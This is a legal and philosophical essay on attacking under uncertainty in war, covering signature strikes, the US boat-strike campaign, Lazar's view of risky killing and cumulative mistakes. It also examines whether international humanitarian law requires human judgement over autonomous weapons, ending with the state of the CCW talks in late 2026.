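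Insisting on individual evidence can also endanger civilians. Suppose an army refuses to attack a member of a group on the grounds that 95 per cent of the group are fighters, but will attack on the word of an informant who is right 80 per cent of the time. It will then kill 20 civilians in every 100 attacks instead of five. Requiring individual evidence therefore makes sense only in addition to a high threshold of probability.

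### How war differs from a trial

Some differences between war and a trial favour the attacker. A conviction blames and punishes someone for what he did. An attack on an enemy soldier does neither, and the law permits it even if the soldier is a conscript who has never fired a shot. The objection that a court would be holding John responsible for what other spectators did therefore has less force against the sniper. Waiting can also do more harm in war, because a fighter whom the sniper spares may later kill someone, whereas nobody dies if John wrongly keeps the price of admission.

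But these points do not help every attacker. Civilians lose protection through their own conduct, much as defendants become guilty through theirs, so an army that knew 95 of 100 villagers were out planting bombs, but not which 95, would be in nearly the same position as the prosecutor with the prisoners. Delay is also dangerous only if the target is dangerous, and a man crossing a yard with a bucket is probably not about to kill anyone.

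Other differences make killing the target harder to justify. An army cannot undo a mistaken killing the way a court can release someone it has wrongly convicted. The man in the yard cannot answer the case against him, as John can, because he does not know there is one. Defenders of sensitivity also point to incentives. If courts held every spectator liable based on a headcount, paying for a ticket would not protect anyone from being sued. Similarly, if an army shoots any man it sees in the compound, the labourers are no safer for staying out of the fighting.

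### The specific-target requirement

Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a class. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but knowing this does not help an attacker tell whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty's wording supports this reading. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and Article 51 forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on its draft likewise called for identification "in a given case".

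Courts and military manuals have taken a similar approach. Dragomir Milošević, who succeeded Galić as commander of the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, argued that attacks were lawful because of the military character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this argument in 2009 and required a case-by-case assessment of the people targeted in each incident. Israel's Targeted Killings judgment requires thoroughly verified information, which Sari reads as information about a particular person. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. Under the American manual, attackers must confirm that a person is the intended target, and being a man of military age is not enough by itself.

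These authorities establish that an attacker must reach a conclusion about this man. They do not clearly establish what evidence the conclusion needs, since "he is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter" is already a statement about him. The American rule on age does not settle this. Age may be insufficient because a whole group shares it, or simply because most men of military age in most places are not fighters. The Milošević judgment better supports requiring evidence about the man himself, because the court rejected an inference from the character of a place to the status of the people there, which is much like the sniper's inference from the compound to the man. But none of the decisions Sari cites concerns a figure as high and well founded as 95 per cent. On balance, the authorities support requiring some evidence about the man himself. If so, this half of premise 4 holds for a probability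 based partly on such evidence, but not for one based on the ration list alone.

The law does let an army kill all 100 men by bombing the compound, if the compound is a barracks and therefore a military objective, and if the expected deaths of the five labourers are not excessive. A sniper who shot the men one by one would kill the same people, but would aim at each labourer, while the bomb is aimed at the barracks. This distinction makes no sense if only deaths count, but it makes more sense if the law also forbids aiming at a person without a reason that concerns that person.

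### Signature strikes

The United States has attacked many people without knowing who they were. Heller writes in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013) that the vast majority of US drone attacks have been signature strikes, aimed at men who fit a profile associated with terrorist activity. In a lecture reported by UCLA, Heller contrasted these with "personality" strikes on known individuals, such as the 2011 strike in Yemen that killed the American-born cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets.

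An attacker does not need to know a target's name, so the legality of a signature strike depends largely on the signature. If a crew in an armed conflict sees men firing a mortar at a base, that behaviour makes the men lawful targets. If the signature is that several men of military age have visited a suspicious house, the attack relies on a generalization about people who do that. The attacker then needs to know how often the generalization is true, and what else would distinguish a militant from a civilian visitor, such as a wedding guest.

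A recent American campaign against suspected drug boats raises the same question in a more extreme form. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the military had carried out more than 60 attacks in the Caribbean and the Pacific and killed over 200 people. The campaign has continued, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports an attack on 30 November. *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (The Intercept, 2025) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". But Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told her they did not need to identify the people on board, only to show a connection to a listed group or an affiliate. Latin Times, relaying CNN, likewise reports that officials told lawmakers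 the campaign relied on intelligence about the vessels.

The first boat, attacked on 2 September 2025, carried 11 people. Nearly all the later strikes killed between one and four. A government source told Turse that such a large crew had always stood out, because it would be a high risk for a cartel. A senior officer later said in a closed briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking. The number on board was evidence that this particular boat did not fit the usual pattern. An attacker who only has to link the vessel to a group has little reason to ask what the passengers were doing there. *Killing Spree*, a study by WOLA, a Washington research and advocacy group, describes victims who had nothing to do with drugs, and others who crewed boats for modest pay because they were poor.

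Just Security's *Expert Q&A on U.S. Military Actions in Venezuela and Boat Strikes* (2025) argues that the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels, so the law of war does not apply and the killings in the boat strikes are murder. It adds that even in a war, the military could target members of a cartel's armed wing, if the cartel had one, but transporting drugs would not amount to direct participation in hostilities. If this is right, better intelligence about who is aboard would not make the strikes lawful, because even people known with certainty to be smugglers would not be lawful targets on that basis.

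### Whether risk makes a killing worse

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that the odds that a victim was innocent affect both how much the killer is to blame and how seriously the killer wronged the victim. Many people would say that they affect only the blame. In Lazar's example Allie, a demolition worker, learns that a sniper is shooting into a crowd. In one version, a radio report and a telescope make her 99 per cent sure that the sniper is a man on the building she was going to demolish. In another, she can only dimly see the man and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper. In both versions she blows up the building and kills him, and he turns out to have been holding a camera. Lazar thinks that she wrongs him more gravely in the version where she was less sure.

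One of Lazar's arguments is that taking a higher risk of killing an innocent person shows less respect for them. Suppose Allie demolishes a building for profit, although there is an 80 per cent chance that someone is inside. Her choice implies that not killing an innocent person is worth at most 1.25 times the profit to her. At a 1 per cent chance, it could be worth up to 100 times the profit. His other argument concerns security, which for him means not having to depend on luck to avoid being wrongfully harmed. Someone who goes ahead at 80 per cent shows that they are willing to kill whenever the risk is that high or lower, so potential victims depend much more on luck than they would if that person accepted only a 1 per cent risk.

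Critics can reply that this measures only how blameworthy Allie is. Lazar answers that the gravity of a wrong does not always depend on how blameworthy the person is. If somebody had secretly given Allie a drug that made her reckless, she might be blameless, but her act would show the same disregard for the victim's life. This answer is persuasive if a person can act disrespectfully without being responsible for the act, which critics may deny.

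Lazar's view can permit some attacks as well as forbid others. In his illustration, killing a person who is certain to be innocent counts as a loss of 100, and the loss falls steadily towards 50 as the person becomes more likely to be a legitimate target. If the chance of innocence is 50 per cent, the loss is 75 and the expected loss is 37.5. On the simpler view, which fixes the loss at 100, the expected loss is 50. An objective worth 40 would therefore justify the killing on Lazar's view but not on the simpler one. The steady fall is a simplification, since he thinks that the wrong grows faster as innocence becomes more likely.

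The argument supports caution, but not a special rule against bare statistics. Under it, the gravity of a wrongful killing depends on the attacker's sincere degree of belief, whatever evidence produced it. If two snipers are each 95 per cent sure, one from the ration list and the other from video, and each kills a labourer, the argument gives no reason to think one killing worse than the other. It also implies that a soldier whom badly calibrated software has wrongly convinced that the risk is 1 per cent commits a lesser wrong than one who knows that it is 20 per cent. That may be fair to the soldier, but someone else decided to issue the software without testing it.

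### A thousand strikes

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each with a 90 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target. It should expect about 100 mistakes. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. The commander can truthfully say of each attack that the target was very probably lawful, while knowing that the campaign will kill many civilians by mistake. To expect no more than one mistake, the army would need 99.9 per cent certainty in every attack.

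By the earlier arithmetic, this campaign may still be justified. If a mistaken attack is again counted as five times as bad as a correct one is good, each attack has an expected value of 0.4, and the whole campaign has an expected value of 400. As long as these values stay the same from one attack to the next, a campaign made up of worthwhile attacks is also worthwhile. Someone who is appalled by 100 mistaken attacks should then ask whether the army gave too little weight to mistakes. If it did, the individual attacks were not justified either.

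Adding up the risk across attacks raises a different problem for a fixed threshold. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have used this problem to argue against absolute prohibitions on killing the innocent. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent, and two men are each 96 per cent likely to be lawful targets. An attacker may shoot either one. But if the probabilities are independent, the chance that both are lawful targets is only 92 per cent, so shooting both fails the test when it counts as one act. Applied to a whole campaign, the threshold would forbid almost any war, because even at 99.99 per cent certainty per attack, the chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 attacks is only about 90 per cent.

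Lazar's principle raises a similar question, because he measures the risk that an action will kill *some* innocent person, not a particular one. If ten people were equally likely to be the one inside the building, Allie would wrong the victim just as much as if only one person could have been there. A general who approves 1,000 attacks may be taking a 10 per cent risk many times or making a single decision that is certain to kill innocent people, depending on how one counts actions. The second description seems more accurate if the general approves a list or a rule for selecting targets without looking at individual cases.

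Decisions that are each reasonable can also add up to a bad policy in more ordinary ways. The gain from each attack may shrink as the attacks continue, because killing the first few bomb-makers might cripple a network but killing the nine-hundredth low-level fighter may achieve little. If the average gain falls by half, the expected value per attack drops from 0.4 to −0.05, and a commander who keeps using the original figure will not notice the change. The same civilians may also face the risk repeatedly. A truck driver with a 1 per cent chance each month of being mistaken for a weapons smuggler has an 11 per cent chance over a year, and a review of any single strike would not reveal this cumulative risk.

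A campaign can also justify checks that a single attack cannot. Suppose that setting up a team of analysts takes resources worth as much as the gain from 20 correct attacks, and that the team would halve the share of mistaken attacks from 10 to 5 per cent. If the gain from one correct attack counts as 1, the benefit is 0.25 per attack. That is too little to justify the team for one attack, but over 1,000 attacks the benefit is 250. Since the duty to verify targets binds those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, which checks count as feasible should arguably depend on the size of the campaign.

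This reading of the duty matters because other rules do not deal with the total number of mistakes. The doubt rule concerns one person or object at a time, and proportionality covers civilians near a lawful target, not the chance that the target is a civilian. No one can add up the mistakes, however, if an army's records hide them. According to documents that The Intercept obtained in 2015, American forces in Afghanistan routinely recorded bystanders killed in drone strikes as "enemies killed in action".

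## Whether the law requires a human to decide

Suppose a munition circles over a front line, searching for self-propelled artillery. Its camera detects a gun in a field, and its software calculates a 99 per cent probability that the match is correct. Tests in similar terrain have shown that such scores are reliable, and the evidence concerns this particular object. The munition destroys the gun before anyone has seen the image. The second half of premise 4 is that the law can allow this. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the attack is unlawful even if the probability was high and reliable.

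### Arguments for a human decision

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". States and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through people, and Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

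The ICRC also argues that nobody can reduce these judgements to numbers in a target profile. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own profit, but loses it while stealing them for the enemy. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

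The examples concern what machines can do, which may change, and a human guard cannot see a thief's motive either. The claim about who must decide would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so it needs a separate justification.

In a 2016 chapter, "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare", Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because a program written in advance cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. They treat an attack as an exercise of state power over individuals and apply ideas from administrative law. In many legal systems, an official who has to consider each licence application may not follow a rule so rigidly that no applicant can ever be an exception. Lieblich and Benvenisti think attackers similarly owe each person they might kill an exercise of discretion.

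This argument is strongest for a civilian who seems to be taking part in hostilities, because a person on the spot might notice something the programmers never considered. It is weaker for enemy soldiers, whom the law lets an army attack because of their status. The argument also seems to rule out accepted uses of artillery, because a crew firing at coordinates exercises no discretion about the individuals at the target, although the officer who chose the coordinates may have.

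In a June 2026 briefing on decision-support systems, where a person formally makes the decision, Human Rights Watch warns that someone who relies on output they cannot question is applying the law to a picture of the situation they cannot test. It therefore calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. On this view, the person who approves a decision must also have the training, information and time to disagree. If the law does require human judgement, this version of the requirement is more sensible than one that requires only approval, which the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would have satisfied.

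### Arguments that the law leaves the means open

Other lawyers, several of whom Sari cites, think that the law imposes duties on people without specifying what they must do in person. William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, considers Article 57 "agnostic" about whether a human or some other entity takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli agrees with the ICRC that all the rules address humans, but he thinks those humans can be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define its parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

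Damian Copeland raises the difficulty that some rules use words such as "doubt", which seem to describe a human state of mind. Sari answers that the doubt rule prescribes only what to do when the information is insufficient. A system that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level does what the rule prescribes.

That answer works only for the kinds of doubt the designers anticipated. If the image of a truck is blurred, the score drops and the weapon holds fire. If a tank's crew are climbing out with their hands up, the weapon may still correctly score it as 99 per cent likely to be a tank, because nobody built the weapon to detect surrender. A soldier watching the same scene might hesitate for a reason that nobody had included in the instructions. This is a good reason to restrict where armies use such weapons, but it doesn't show that the word "doubt" excludes them.

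### How verification divides between operator and weapon

Sari examines who performs each of the four parts of the verification duty in two configurations, both modelled on Israeli weapons.

The first is the Harpy, the munition that homes in on radars. An army can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and it aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition. The operator normally assigns a target to each bomb before release, but Sari imagines a more autonomous system of this type that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds, and divides its attack among them.

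| Part of the duty | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals; the weapon listens for signals in its area | People prepare target profiles; the weapon searches the area with its sensors |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares the signal with the library | People set the required confidence; the weapon compares images with features it has learned |
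| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Confirming the specific target | The weapon, just before it strikes | The weapon, which also has to keep track of the target until it strikes |

In both cases, people decide that a certain kind of object is a lawful target. But the second system has to do more, and can fail in more ways, because it relies on proxies. If it adjusted its own profiles as it learned, it would start to change the legal category that people had set, as well as apply it.

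The duty to confirm the specific target poses a problem for the ICRC's position. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, just as some treaty rules apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. Sari replies that the duty concerns the specific object under attack, which does not yet exist at activation. The user therefore cannot complete the duty at that point, and part of it is left to the weapon.

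If so, anyone who holds that machines may never make legal assessments has two options. One is to conclude, as Lieblich and Benvenisti do, that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, which is further than the ICRC and most states go. The other is to give up the absolute rule and ask which parts of verification a machine performs well enough.

The ICRC has a better reply than this choice suggests. Activation can be the right moment for verification if the area contains practically nothing else that the weapon might mistake for a target. Suppose that 20 vehicles in an area could trigger the weapon. If the user has good evidence that all 20 are enemy tanks, the user has verified whichever one the weapon hits, without knowing which it will be. But if one is a farmer's tractor, the user knows only that 95 per cent of the group are lawful targets, and is in the same position as the sniper with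 the ration list. The ICRC's proposals come close to requiring an area with nothing to mistake for a target. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to situations without civilians, and restrict how long and how widely they operate.

The disagreement is about areas that contain both tanks and tractors, where a reliable machine can tell them apart but its user cannot do so in advance. Sari has the stronger textual argument, because the treaty makes people responsible for verification but does not say they must perform every step of it. On his account, people must still define the legal category, set the required confidence and choose the conditions of use. So the second half of premise 4 is probably true for the final confirmation of a target, but not for the legal judgements that come before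 it. States have not agreed on this reading of the treaty.

Confirming the target is also not the last legal step. The attacker still has to assess proportionality, which depends on where the target is and who is around it. Sari sees three ways to do this after activation:

- The weapon can send what it sees to a person, which slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI lacks the judgement for this.
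- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which makes it much less useful in places where people live.

The third option is the easiest to reconcile with both positions, because the machine never has to weigh a life against a military gain.

### Whether a machine can be a "reasonable attacker"

The reasonable-attacker standard concerns what a person would have believed given the information available, but a weapon has no beliefs to assess. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable person who had seen the same sensor data would have fired, or whether the people who chose, tested and activated the weapon acted reasonably.

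An attack can be unreasonable even if the decision to use the weapon was reasonable. Suppose that in 1,000 comparable attacks, human crews would misidentify 40 targets and an autonomous weapon would misidentify 10. Six of those 10 are mistakes that no crew would make, such as attacking a school bus in daylight. Those six attacks are unreasonable if each is judged by whether a reasonable person who saw the target would have fired. But it may have been reasonable to choose the weapon because it makes 30 fewer mistakes, unless its users knew about the problem with buses and could have kept it away from roads.

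The second question fits the treaty better, because its duties apply to those who plan or decide on an attack. Sari similarly treats whether a reasonable commander would accept the weapon's confidence level as a question about how good the system and its programming are. The first question is still useful in an investigation, since a mistake that any observer would have avoided suggests that somebody skipped a feasible check.

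Judging the people also means judging decisions they made long before the attack, which makes it less clear what information was "available". Suppose the weapon's camera recorded children beside the target, but the software detected only vehicles. If the weapon sent the video back and an operator ignored it, the operator had the information. If the weapon had no link to an operator, nobody had it. Treating the video as unavailable in that case would reward armies for building weapons that do not transmit what they record. It would be better to ask whether the developers could feasibly have made the weapon use or transmit the video.

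### When a better machine may be required

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the law may even require an army to use a machine. Sari reads the duty to do "everything feasible" as requiring the most effective means reasonably available. He also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee concluded in 2000 that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. If a unit has software that would reveal civilians its crews tend to miss, its commander needs a good reason not to use it.

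Sari says the same duty requires human operators to take part where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal. Using both will often give the best result. Suppose that in 100 attacks, crews alone would mistake eight civilians for targets, a machine alone would mistake four, and a machine with a crew checking its results would mistake two. The duty then favours the combination, and the ICRC would have no reason to object.

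The two positions conflict only if adding a person makes the results worse or takes too long. Suppose the crew's check takes five minutes and most targets would be gone by then. Sari thinks an army may then leave all four parts of verification to the machine, if the machine can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. If the ICRC is right that a person must make the legal determination, the army has to let those targets go or send crews who can decide faster. With these figures, unaided crews would make eight mistakes instead of four.

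Supporters of a human requirement can answer that the machine's error rate may be higher in battle and that faster attacks can mean more mistakes in total. Human Rights Watch adds the legal argument that a party cannot use lack of time as an excuse for inadequate precautions when its own choice of method caused the shortage. Planners who set out to strike 1,000 targets in a day have chosen their time pressure, unlike a force facing a launcher that is about to fire.

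It is less clear whether an army must acquire better technology. A poor army does not break the law merely because a rich one has better sensors. A state that could easily afford a better system is harder to excuse, especially if it buys a faster weapon without the part that recognizes civilians.

### Weapons review and records

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Much of the human judgement about an autonomous weapon has to happen during this review. Article 36 clearly covers weapons that select their own targets. Whether it covers decision-support software is less clear, because the software applies no force itself but may form part of a new method of warfare.

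Reviewers need to know how often a probabilistic system is wrong in each kind of place where the army plans to use it. The ICRC sets a stricter condition, arguing that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it is like "blind firing". It thinks this is likely true of complex swarms that rely on machine learning, because people can predict their behaviour only through probability distributions.

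The objection to probability distributions goes too far. Artillery officers also use a probability distribution to describe where shells will land, and the law allows artillery if the shells fall close enough to the target, given the surroundings. The important questions are whether people know the distribution for the conditions they face and whether the likely errors are acceptable there. The ICRC's objection to weapons that keep learning after activation is stronger, because such a weapon may behave differently when it strikes than it did when reviewers tested it.

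Updates raise the same difficulty more slowly, because each retraining produces a version nobody has reviewed. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance and require new tests for anything outside it. Human Rights Watch rules out fielding the system first and learning how it behaves by using it on real people.

An autonomous weapon can leave better evidence of an attack than a human crew does. It can store the image, the confidence score, the threshold, the software version and the name of the person who activated it. An investigator could run the same image through the same software and test what change would have stopped the attack, which is impossible with an officer's memory of three minutes in a ship's operations room. But a munition that destroys itself also destroys its stored records, so it has to be designed to transmit them.

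A neural network may produce an output without a reason that a person can follow. Human experts sometimes cannot explain their judgements either. Michael Riley, for example, could not say why he thought the contact near HMS Gloucester was a missile. A rule that required a stated reason for every identification would therefore exclude some good human judgements too. A more realistic rule would require the people involved to explain why they used the weapon in that area and with that threshold.

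### When nobody was at fault

Suppose a weapon with an error rate of 1 per cent destroys a family's car. The engineers had tested the weapon properly, the reviewers had approved it for open country, and the commander used it there after checking for civilian traffic. The car came down an unmapped track. No one can be convicted, because no one intended to attack civilians or was careless.

This can happen without autonomous weapons, and the Vincennes inquiry likewise found nobody culpable. Autonomy makes it harder to tell such accidents from cases where someone was at fault, because more people contribute and each can blame another. The tester may say the commander used the weapon in the wrong place, and the commander may say the problem wasn't in the test report. If each was slightly careless, the combined failure may be serious even though no one's part in it amounts to a crime.

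The draft that states were negotiating in June 2026, as Sari quotes it, provides that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, welcomed similar wording in an earlier version but said that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. That is a fair objection to simply naming an officer to take the blame. Naming an officer gives investigators someone to question and gives the officer a reason to check the weapon's limits beforehand, but it would be unjust to punish the officer for an error nobody could have foreseen.

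States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Whether a reasonable mistake counts as a violation depends on the disputed meaning of distinction (see "How much doubt the law allows"). If it does not, the family in the car has no claim under that rule. States could close this gap by agreeing to compensate victims of such errors without proof of fault, which would also give states a financial reason to reduce the error rate.

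### Where states stood in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding.

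Sari analyses the group's draft of 5 June 2026. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, but excludes those for which people have already determined the specific target or group of targets. It calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which depends on the context and need not be constant or direct. One clause requires commanders to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for how the assessments are made. This is the point on which Sari and the ICRC disagree, and the draft does not resolve it.

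The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Late in the talks, the chair had made the wording on predictability stricter. The June text asked for critical functions to be "adequately" predictable, but the chair explained in another transcript that he had removed that qualifier and added a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, as well as its operation. Turkey said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a third transcript. The report is therefore evidence of what states could accept as a basis for further work, but much weaker evidence of what the law already requires.

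Support for further rules was broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October. But the treaty's parties decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto, and their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of a stronger outcome.

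American forces follow a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which Sari cites, defines autonomous weapons in the usual way and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, like the June text, does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not require a person to approve each target, so the munition over the front line could comply with it.
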